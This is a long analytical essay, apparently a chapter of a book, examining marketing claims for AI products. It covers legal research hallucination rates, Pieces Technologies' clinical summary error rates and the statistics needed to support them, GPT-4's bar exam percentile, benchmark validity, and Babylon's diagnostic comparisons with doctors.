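Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4, but none came near zero. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. It searched a limited collection of practice articles, so it often found nothing useful. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for false statements.

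Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool described one Supreme Court decision as holding the opposite of what it held. It also reported that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because the link leads to a real decision and a lawyer has to read it to find the problem.

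LexisNexis could still defend its slogan on a narrow reading, in which a citation is hallucination-free if it links to a real document. In an example from the study, someone asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and the tool named a real case by a different judge. That citation meets the narrow standard, but so would the citations of a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*. When LexisNexis released a second version of the product later in 2024, it wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and repeated the promise about linked citations. Thomson Reuters was less consistent in how it defined the term. One executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes, while another defined it as any plausible answer that is completely false.

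LexisNexis addressed its slogan to lawyers, and a careful one might notice the word "linked". Most lawyers would probably still expect a sound citation to support the sentence it follows, since that is its purpose, and the slogan was false if read that way.

The vendors can fairly object to the percentages. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say their results don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. A competitor that advertised "Westlaw is wrong a third of the time" would repeat Workado's mistake. But the vendors had promised near-perfection for legal research, with no exception for hard questions, and 202 questions were enough to refute that. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 34 of them, which puts its rate on similar questions somewhere between 12% and 23%.

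The study covers products from the spring of 2024, one of them apparently built on GPT-4, and Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the tests. The figures therefore don't show how well the current versions perform.

### Pieces Technologies and one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment from their medical records. In a press release about its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, which it guaranteed by contract. A list of highlights in the same release gives the figure as "<.001", without the word "severe".

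The company later advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive. The two limits are equal, and they are a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure. A hospital could not have told from the advertisement whether the software had improved that much or somebody had added a percent sign to ".001".

The 2023 release also compared the company's rate with human error, citing studies in which as many as 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors. This is a poor baseline because a patient's record may contain years of notes by many people, while the company's rate apparently applied to single summaries. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each, so a rate of 0.1% per summary could have affected up to 1.4% of patients. The 10% also included every kind of serious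 error, while the company counted only severe hallucinations.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces over these claims. In his press release he called the metrics "likely inaccurate", but he did not publish a corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The company insisted that its rate was accurate, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). It said the dispute was about how it had reported errors on its own severity scale, and pointed out that the industry had no common scale.

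### How many summaries Pieces would have to check

Even without knowing what Pieces tested, a buyer can work out how much evidence its claim would need. Suppose the true rate of severe errors is *p*, and reviewers check *n* summaries chosen at random. The chance that they find no errors at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5%, a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

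p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To get below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries without a single severe error.

One error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 summaries, and three errors would raise it to about 775,000.

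By the time of the settlement, Pieces had announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised rate, no more than 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination.

Checking the summaries is the expensive part. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI company Mendel found that a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work. If clinicians looked only for severe errors and spent five minutes on each summary, the job would cost $3.75 million at $150 an hour, which a company with several large hospital customers might be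 able to afford. But a clinician can't compare a long hospital record with its summary in five minutes without missing errors.

### What counts as severe

Pieces could also reach an error rate of 1 in 100,000 by defining errors narrowly. The figures in this table are invented, and every row describes the same 100,000 summaries.

| What the company counts | Summaries affected | Rate it can advertise |
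|---|---|---|
| Any invented content | 2,000 | 2% |
| Invented content about treatment | 400 | 0.4% |
| Invented content that most clinicians would expect to cause harm if nobody corrected it | 40 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Invented content that did harm a patient | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

The third row is close to the definition of a "major" error used by Abridge, a company that also sells AI documentation tools to hospitals. Without the words "if nobody corrected it", errors caught by an alert nurse would not count against the software, and the last row would partly measure how alert the nurses were.

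No row includes omissions, because leaving something out isn't a hallucination, but omissions can be far more common. In a pilot described by Stanford University (2026), feedback on 100 AI-drafted summaries identified omissions in 25% and hallucinations in 2%. The pilot's most serious case was also an omission. A summary mentioned that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the treatment course was complete and the tablets were meant to prevent a different problem. One physician thought this was likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk.

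With only a handful of severe errors in 300,000 summaries, one disagreement like this could decide whether the company's claim holds. Even careful graders disagree fairly often. When a fourth grader rescored 48 answers for Magesh and colleagues, the results matched in 41 cases, or 85%. That is respectable for legal work and enough to distinguish a rate of 17% from zero, but at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the graders' disagreements would far outnumber the errors.

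Pieces was right that it had no common scale. Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, still say that structured methods for assessing the risks of AI-written clinical summaries are limited. They adapted a method that engineers use to rank possible failures by severity and likelihood. Without a standard, a company has good reason to invent its own scale, but it then has to explain that scale to its customers.

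Some researchers publish their severity rules along with their results. *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of chatbots that answer legal questions, has a language model score each hallucination from 1 to 5 and discards anything below 4. Readers can at least see that a cut-off of 3 might change the results even if the chatbot stayed the same. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models read Indian prescriptions, goes further by counting invented medicines, invented clinical values and invented administrative details separately. It reports these counts instead of one combined rate because a rate alone doesn't show whether it is based on a few events or many.

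### Errors that reviewers miss

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they notice only a fraction *s* of them, a clean result supports a weaker bound:

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

Reviewers who catch half of the severe errors would have to check 600,000 summaries to support the claim. If Pieces relied on busy hospital staff to report problems, and they reported one in ten, the company would need 3 million summaries without a single report. A company that ignores unreported errors can easily underestimate its error rate. Twenty complaints about 5.4 million summaries give an apparent rate of 1 in 270,000, but if staff reported only 5% of the severe errors, the real rate would be 1 in 13,500.

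The most serious errors may also be the hardest to notice. Abridge's guidance treats a slightly wrong dose as especially severe because it is easy to overlook. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested AI answers about European heart-disease guidelines. Two thirds of the confirmed hallucinations were wrong numerical thresholds or misstatements of how strong a recommendation was and when it applied, while only about a tenth were invented attributions.

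The same study used an automated checker, which avoids paying clinicians to read 300,000 summaries. The checker flagged 606 possible errors. Experts audited them and found that 284 were hallucinations and 235 were the checker's own mistakes. Most of the rest came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Experts can remove false alarms like these, at some expense, but auditing the flags can't reveal errors the checker missed, which are a bigger problem for a seller's claim.

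A company can estimate *s* by planting known errors in some of the summaries and counting how many its reviewers find. The planted errors should include wrong doses and omitted treatment dates, because reviewers who catch an invented operation may still miss these errors.

### What the Texas settlement requires

Whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, the settlement requires it to disclose clearly what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Pieces also may not mislead customers about its products' accuracy or testing. It must tell hospitals about the software's known limitations, including the risks to patients if the output is wrong. The settlement lasts five years, but Pieces can ask Texas to end it after one. It also binds successors, and Smarter Technologies has since bought the company, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires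 Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

The settlement does not set a maximum error rate or define "severe". That seems sensible for a product without an agreed scale, particularly as the buyers are hospitals, which employ people who can judge a disclosed definition. But a company can still disclose a poor method. Pieces could state that it counts only the errors staff report, and Texas would then have to argue that the advertisement was misleading despite the disclosure.

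A useful disclosure might read: "Physicians compared 40,000 randomly chosen summaries from six hospitals with the full records. They found three severe hallucinations, meaning invented content that most clinicians would expect to harm the patient if uncorrected. In a separate test, the physicians caught 80% of planted errors." This would be impressive evidence. The observed rate would be below 8 per 100,000, but three errors in 40,000 are also compatible with a true rate of about 19 per 100,000, or 24 after allowing for errors the physicians missed. The company could honestly advertise "fewer than 1 in 4,000", a claim 25 times weaker than the one Pieces made.

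## Exam scores as credentials: GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, so its claim, unlike DoNotPay's, was based on a test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the bottom 10%.

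Half of the exam's points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. For the other half, candidates write six essays and complete two longer tasks using documents that the examiners supply. Most states that use the exam pass anyone who scores at least 270.

GPT-4's result was a large jump. Three months earlier, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), by Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, had reported that an older GPT model trailed human candidates by about 17% on the multiple-choice questions. Bommarito and Katz then tested GPT-4 with colleagues from Casetext, a company already selling lawyers a GPT-4 product called CoCounsel. Casetext's press release, quoted in LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), said the implications "go far beyond passing the bar exam". Katz's university, Illinois Tech, went further, announcing in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that the result proved AI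 could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

OpenAI wrote in the abstract of its GPT-4 report that the model was less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios, and it warned users that the model still invented facts. The top 10% bar exam figure spread much further than these caveats.

### Top 10% of whom?

OpenAI gave no source for its percentile, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure roughly matched a chart in which a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

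Many people who fail the bar exam in July retake it in February. In Illinois, about 60% of February candidates in 2021 were repeaters. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters in the state passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile on the Illinois July chart.

Even in July, roughly 23% of candidates nationally are retaking the exam, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates and with those who passed.

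| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows depend on assumptions, because nobody publishes those distributions. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, which is twice their average on the multiple-choice half. He derived the spread from New York's pass rate, and his percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's distance above the average, in standard deviations, is then

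(298 − 287.6) ÷ 35 ≈ 0.3

which puts it ahead of about 62% of first-time candidates. About 31% of them score below 270 and fail. Leaving those out, GPT-4 beats

(62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

of the people who passed. Martínez's abstract gives this figure as about 48%, but his results section agrees with the calculation.

The people who passed the exam are the best available stand-in for practising lawyers, though not a very good one. They have only just qualified, and a score far above the pass mark does little for their careers, so many probably stop studying once they expect to pass. GPT-4's 45th percentile therefore doesn't mean it was better than 45% of practising lawyers.

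The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their paper was mainly about whether GPT-4 passed and mentioned the percentile only in passing. But few readers of an advertisement that said "top 10% of bar exam takers" would guess that most of the comparison group had already failed the exam. The advertiser would be in much the same position as Litton, whose survey of "independent" technicians covered only those it had authorised.

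### How the essays were graded

The written half of the exam matters most for a comparison with lawyers because writing is closer to their daily work. It is also the half where GPT-4's score is least certain. Katz and his colleagues graded the essays themselves, using sample answers published by Maryland's bar examiners as a guide. The examiners describe these answers as successful, but neither average nor perfect, and do not disclose the marks they received.

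Official graders work from a detailed list of points for each question. They train by marking 30 practice essays until their scores agree. For the new version of the exam, NCBE (2026) describes a system in which two graders mark each answer and reconcile their differences. Katz's graders were lawyers, but they had no reported training in bar grading, used no rubric and at first knew that they were marking GPT-4's work. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who awarded the same marks or higher. This somewhat reduces the concern about bias, but the independent lawyers apparently had no rubric either.

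Martínez calculates that if the written answers deserved just nine points fewer, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that half of the exam. But only a grading error of more than 28 points would turn the pass into a fail, and Martínez accepts that GPT-4 very probably passed.

The multiple-choice score is much more reliable. Martínez ran the questions 50 times and got 75.6% right on average, against 75.7% in the original study. GPT-4's score rose from 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer each question to 79.5% when he added worked examples and told it to respond as if taking the bar exam. Those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates. Most customers type something closer to the plain request, so a seller who advertises the higher score should check that its product adds the examples and instructions for them.

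### Law exams since GPT-4

Newer models do much better than GPT-4 on some legal tests. In 2023 GPT-4 scored around the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), four models released in 2025 correctly answered between 93.5% and 98.7% of the 77 questions on an official test at the first attempt.

AI models' written answers have improved as well. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) describes an experiment by law professors in Maryland, who graded GPT-5.5 on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from A+ to B+, which were good but perhaps no better than those OpenAI's o3 earned a year earlier. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law, then graded answers from their colleagues and from AI models without knowing which were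 which. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. This is better evidence for a claim that AI matches experts than a bar exam percentile from Illinois, because the humans were experts and answered the same questions. However, it only supports a claim about explaining contract law, not about representing a client.

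Models have done less well on some exams in other countries. Two of eight models reached the usual pass mark on essays from the Thai bar exam, compared with 15 of 42 students, according to *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026). The two that passed, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tied with the second-best student. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on Indian multiple-choice exams. But when five advocates marked written papers from the exam for lawyers who file cases in India's Supreme Court, all five gave the human answers a higher total. The model was competitive mainly on the ethics paper, where three of the five advocates preferred its answers.

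Some companies now test models on legal work instead. In Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, met every requirement on only 7.1% of tasks. Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* (2026) gives the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, an average score of 78.7% on tasks for junior lawyers at large firms. The tasks and models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. A model that usually meets each requirement may still rarely meet all of them. A buyer who plans to check and correct every draft may care more about the average, while one who plans to send drafts to clients unchecked needs to know how often they are completely right. Harvey sells legal AI and Mercor sells help with training it, so neither is neutral.

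### What a pass leaves untested

In 2015 Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who doesn't speak French, won the French-language Scrabble world championship after memorising a French word list. For almost anyone else, winning that tournament would be excellent evidence of fluent French, because people normally learn words by reading and talking. Richards learned them from a list, so his win didn't show that he could speak the language.

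As with the tax chatbot, a model's bar exam score may not show that it can practice law. A law graduate who knows the deadline for suing over a broken contract has usually also learned that clients get dates wrong, but a model that can state the deadline may not account for those mistakes.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-4 include a mix of high and low scores that would be unlikely for a person with the same bar exam score. GPT-4 did about as well on the bar exam as on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for postgraduate applicants, where it reached the 99th percentile. But it scored only around the 54th percentile on that test's writing section, and between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature. It also scored 60 out of 150 on an American mathematics contest for older pupils, but only 30 out of 150 on an easier one.

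Some of these skills may have improved since, but errors also matter differently on an exam than in advice to a client. GPT-4 passed while getting about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong. Examiners can tolerate that in a person because a sensible new lawyer looks up the law before advising anyone. A chatbot may give a customer the wrong answer without looking it up first.

Martínez adds that the exam tests general legal principles rather than the law of any one state, and that multiple-choice questions don't resemble a lawyer's work. Human candidates must answer from memory. GPT-4 had no reference books either, but Martínez considers its exam effectively open-book because it was trained on so much text. This makes the score less useful for comparing GPT-4's intelligence with a human's, though it hardly matters to a customer, who only needs the answer to be right.

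Researchers outside law have also inferred expertise from exam scores. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested ten models on sample papers for professional certificates in privacy and AI governance. GPT-5 answered 93.4% of the questions on American privacy law correctly, and the researchers concluded that the best models had demonstrated "substantial expertise". The questions were nearly all multiple choice, so "substantial knowledge" would have been a safer conclusion. Babylon made a similar comparison with a doctors' exam.

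### Questions the model may have seen

A model may also do well because the exam questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI looked for it by taking three 50-character strings from each exam question and searching the training data for exact matches. It found none for the bar exam.

*Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, argues that one must assume GPT-4 had seen all earlier bar questions and answers, and that OpenAI's documentation did not mention whether it had checked for this. The second point is wrong, because the appendix to OpenAI's report includes the check. But an exact-match search can miss reworded questions, and bar preparation sites are full of them. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's finding because they don't have the training data.

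Human candidates also practise on old questions, so it isn't cheating to train a model on similar ones. The problem arises when a model recalls the answer to a particular question but can't answer a new one on the same rule.

One way to check for memorisation without access to the training data is to compare a model's scores on old exams with its score on a new one. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a study of Japanese legal AI, tested an open model from Alibaba this way. Without any legal tuning, the model scored between 69 and 94 out of 175 on the multiple-choice exams from 2019 to 2023, averaging 83.4. It scored 88 on the 2026 exam. If the model had memorised the old answers, it should have done better on the old exams.

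This is encouraging, but the check would miss a modest effect, because the same system's score can vary by 10 to 16 points between runs and some years' papers are harder than others. When the researchers let the model look up legal material, its score on the new paper rose to 104, which only matched its worst result on the old ones. The check also provides no evidence about GPT-4, which is a different model. A seller could run a similar check by testing its product, preferably several times, on an exam published after training ended.

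### What exam scores are good for

Exams still have advantages over most evidence that AI companies offer. People outside the company wrote them, often for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and thousands of candidates have taken them under the same rules. A rival or a regulator can buy the questions and repeat the test, as Martínez did, which was not possible with Pieces Technologies' hallucination rate.

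NCBE (2026) chose the subjects and skills for the new bar exam after a nationwide study of what lawyers need in their first three years. The old exam's multiple-choice part was also meant to test legal reasoning and analysis rather than recall, according to *Thomson* (2026), a report on a set of AI models that uses 608 of those questions as a benchmark. On Martínez's own estimates, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at about the 62nd, so GPT-4 had clearly learned something that GPT-3.5 had not.

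Good advice also requires knowledge. A chatbot that can't tell when a deadline expires is of little use, however well it interviews the client. Sellers therefore have good reason not to market a product as a legal expert if it scores low, and to start testing it on clients' problems if it scores high. Some have taken a small step toward such testing. The legal AI company Descrybe launched a product in March 2026 by comparing it with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 200 bar questions, and it also checked whether the reasoning behind each answer was sound, according to LawNext's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026).

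A seller whose only evidence is an exam score could honestly advertise that score if it named the exam, the model and any comparison group. Claiming that the product "knows the law like a lawyer" would already be a stretch, because the exam tests only part of what lawyers know. Claiming that it "advises you like a lawyer" would require different evidence.

### Benchmarks without a human baseline

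The bar exam at least comes with human scores, which most AI benchmarks lack. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline.

Researchers can use a benchmark to compare two models without a human baseline, but a company needs one if it uses the same benchmark to claim that its product matches a professional.

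Only 53.4% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review gave any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers sometimes disagreed when coding the same paper.

About 38% of the benchmarks reused human exams or other existing material. Bean and colleagues warn that reuse increases the risk of contamination and can carry over features that made sense only for people. For instance, the organisers of a mathematics contest that bans calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those problems may not predict how it handles awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

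### When two validity tests disagree

Developers have responded by building benchmarks that look more like paid work. These may be better than exams, but a benchmark with realistic tasks doesn't necessarily measure anything new. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard. Four of them, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, are meant to represent professional work or the use of software over several steps. The dataset covers 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings twice, but only 96 had scores on all 12.

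Zhu first looked at how those 96 sets of scores correlated across benchmarks. If the economic benchmarks measured a separate ability, their scores should have moved together in a way that the other benchmarks' scores did not. Instead, models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on all of them, with an average correlation of 0.79.

Zhu then tried to predict each economic score from the other 11 benchmarks. Three underlying factors gave more accurate predictions than one general score, which suggests that the benchmarks measure more than one thing. The improvement was small, about 4% of the variation in scores, and it appeared only with linear methods, which fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, the general score gave more accurate predictions.

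Both findings can be true, because the 12 benchmarks may reflect several abilities that the economic ones share with the rest. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, which fits this explanation. But a company could cite the prediction result as proof that its economic benchmark measures something special, and a critic could cite the structural result to show that it doesn't. Zhu recommends running both tests and stating which one a validity claim rests on.

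In a study of 56 benchmarks and 53 models, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) also found that benchmarks with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks with the same label. A seller who advertises the top score on a "reasoning" benchmark may simply have a model that is good overall.

These correlations suggest that models' abilities go together, but they don't refute the case against exam scores. They only describe how models compare with one another, so they can't reveal a weakness that all the models share. If no model ever asked a client for a missing date, the rankings would look the same. Zhu's study also has no data on how the models performed in actual jobs, so neither of its tests can establish criterion validity.

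### A test with analysts as the yardstick

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, GAUGE, that comes much closer to the evidence needed to claim that a product matches human experts. Each of its 196 tasks gives the participant three years of a company's accounts. The participant must build a spreadsheet that forecasts the company's finances and estimates its share value, then write a short investor memo and list the sources of the main assumptions.

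Marking this work is difficult because good analysts disagree. Lu and colleagues took spreadsheets that different professionals had built for the same company and graded one against another, using the other as the answer key. The median score was only 0.33 out of 1, so most of the experts would have failed a benchmark that used a single expert's answer as its key. In the 14 comparisons of share prices based on the same year's data, the two prices were never within 10% of each other.

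GAUGE therefore scores facts and judgments differently. Computer code checks facts, such as whether the balance sheet balances. For some judgments, such as the rate used to discount future profits, the score depends on whether the answer falls within the range professionals use, based on 1,001 professional valuations. An AI judge marks qualities such as whether the revenue forecast follows from the company's business. Passing an item earns 60 points and excellent work earns 100, but a serious structural error caps the total. One spreadsheet passed 96% of its checks, but its score was capped at 40 because its balance sheet never balanced.

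Lu and colleagues checked the AI judge against human experts. The judge matched the experts' consensus in 86.7% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 89.4%. Many developers skip this step. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrected for chance.

Then 55 people took the test, each completing three tasks. They got the same materials as the models and also had no internet access.

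| Participants | Tasks completed | Score on completed tasks | Score with unfinished tasks as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 100% | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| 18 junior analysts | 94% | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| 25 finance students | 81% | 53.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude Fable 5, the best of 24 models | 100% | 53.4 | 53.4 |

The groups barely overlapped. With unfinished tasks counted as zero, the weakest senior analyst scored 83.8 and the strongest junior 76.6. This is good evidence that GAUGE measures something analysts gain with experience, and it helps readers interpret the model's score of 53.4. Claude Fable 5 did better than the average student but worse than 15 of the 18 juniors and every senior. Its advantage over the students came entirely from finishing every task, since the two scored almost the same on completed work.

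The comparison with the juniors depends more on the scoring. Fable 5 passed more of the mechanical items than the juniors did (93% against 86%) and more of the judgment items (78% against 59%), and it made fewer serious structural errors. Its total was lower, probably because GAUGE gives so much extra credit for excellent work, so a company that only wanted an acceptable first draft might reasonably prefer the model. The seniors were ahead of the model on both the judgment items, with 89%, and the total.

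The time limits were also unequal. Fable 5 took about 20 minutes per task and could not use more than 30, while the people had no such limit and typically took three to five hours. A seller could fairly advertise the speed, but the study doesn't show how well the model would do with a whole afternoon or a senior analyst with half an hour.

GAUGE doesn't measure whether anyone's valuation would help an investor make a good decision. It rewards work that resembles professional practice, and professionals can share the same mistakes. The task also doesn't involve questioning a company's managers or explaining a valuation to a sceptical client. Trials with real users can test some of these things.

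The clean separation between students, juniors and seniors is also a finding about people. A later model that scored 88 would match the seniors on GAUGE, but might do so without the judgment that their scores reflect. Lu and colleagues saw a hint of this when they trained a model on successful attempts at similar tasks. Its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, mostly on items marked against the range of professional answers, while its score for assumptions fell by 4.9. The model had apparently learned what numbers analysts tend to use, without getting better at choosing the ones that suited the company.

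## Claims to diagnose better than doctors: Babylon and Microsoft

Babylon Health, a British company, sold online doctor's appointments and ran a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, suggested causes and advised them how urgently to get help. In June 2018 it announced that its AI had matched practising doctors in several tests. One test used questions like those in the exam that general practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors, must pass to work independently. The AI scored 81%, compared with an average pass mark of 72% over five years, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors in global healthcare first* (2018).

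In June 2025, Microsoft made the bolder claim that its diagnostic orchestrator, software that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors, had solved up to 85% of a set of difficult medical journal cases. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) called this rate "more than four times higher" than that of a group of experienced physicians.

Unlike Pieces Technologies, both companies published papers that describe their tests in detail, and both papers are more cautious than the announcements.

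### Babylon's 81%

The Royal College of General Practitioners sets the exam but doesn't publish past papers, so Babylon used practice material, according to MobiHealthNews' *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*. Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, describe 51 practice cases. Fifteen came from the College's self-test for the written paper, and 36 came from two revision books for the Clinical Skills Assessment, in which candidates see role-playing patients. The software received all the facts of the written cases at once, but in the clinical skills cases it started with the patient's main complaint and received other facts only if it asked for them.

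Babylon counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the software's top three suggestions. The software met this standard in 13 of the 15 written cases (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 consultations (75%). The 81% figure doesn't appear in the paper. It is probably the average of these two percentages, which gives the 15 written cases as much weight as the 36 consultations. Over all 51 cases, the software got 40 right, or 78%.

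The small number of cases matters more than the averaging. A score of 40 out of 51 is compatible with a true success rate between about 65% and 88%, and four more mistakes would have lowered the software's score below 72%.

The 72% is also a poor benchmark because it is the pass mark for the whole exam, including treatment and communication, while Babylon tested only diagnosis. Pulse's *Babylon claims its in-app clinical advice is ‘on par’ with GPs* wrongly reported it as "the average mark for real-life doctors". Pulse is a magazine for GPs, so patients probably misread the comparison too.

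Razzaki and colleagues wrote that their results did not demonstrate an ability to pass the full exam, but the announcement described the AI as "sitting the exam for the first time". They added in footnotes that Babylon had not yet released the version tested, and that they were not suggesting the chatbot "provides a diagnosis". But Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, told the press that anyone could now have free health advice "on par with top-rated practising clinicians".

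The College's vice chair, Martin Marshall, called the claim that the software had beaten the average candidate "dubious". In a statement printed in HTN's *Apps and algorithms may ‘support but will never replace’ GPs, says RCGP* (2018), he objected that revision materials do not necessarily reflect the range or standard of the real questions. The College was not neutral. It had already accused Babylon's service for the National Health Service, GP at Hand, of "cherry-picking" patients and leaving the complex ones to other practices. But Marshall was right about the questions, and Babylon could have answered him only by testing its software on questions the College had kept secret.

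### Seven doctors and 100 invented patients

Babylon also tested its software against doctors. Independent practitioners wrote 100 cases, and GPs played the patients. Seven other GPs, hired for the experiment, and the software each interviewed these patients and listed possible conditions. An independent senior doctor judged the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. The last column of the table leaves out Doctor B, who saw the most patients and did worst at finding the right condition.

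| Measure | Babylon | Average of seven doctors | Average without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that included the right condition | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.2% |
| Average share of a list that was right | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Lists the independent judge found acceptable | 83.0% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Advice that was urgent enough to be safe | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

Coiera (2018), a professor of medical informatics, pointed out in *Paper Review* that without Doctor B, the humans beat the software on every measure of diagnostic accuracy. Dropping the weakest doctor after seeing the results is unfair, because real patients sometimes get a weak doctor. But if removing one of the seven doctors can change the winner, the study can't show how the software compares with GPs in general.

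Babylon described the software's accuracy as comparable to the doctors'. This is a non-inferiority claim, meaning that the software is not meaningfully worse, and the study was too small to support it. If every consultation is treated as independent, the results are compatible with the software finding the right condition about 12 percentage points less often than the doctors.

The safety result was better for Babylon. Software can get a perfect safety score by sending everybody to hospital, so the judge also marked whether the advice was too cautious. Babylon's advice was appropriate in 90.0% of cases and the doctors' in 90.5%, so it had not achieved its safety score simply by sending more people to hospital. Still, Coiera noted that nobody had tested whether any of these differences could be due to chance.

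Coiera also objected to the choice of cases. Every patient had a condition that the software already covered, and it did not cover skin problems, pregnancy or children's illnesses. He went too far when he compared this to testing software on its own training data, because Razzaki and colleagues kept their training and test cases separate. The selection is still a problem because GPs can't choose which conditions their patients might have.

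In another test, the scoring rule determined whether the software or the doctors scored higher. Babylon gave its software and three doctors 30 cases from an earlier study of symptom checkers. The doctors' first suggestion was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the software. When any of the top three suggestions could count, the software scored 96.7% and the doctors 90.3%. Babylon had used this more generous rule for its exam score.

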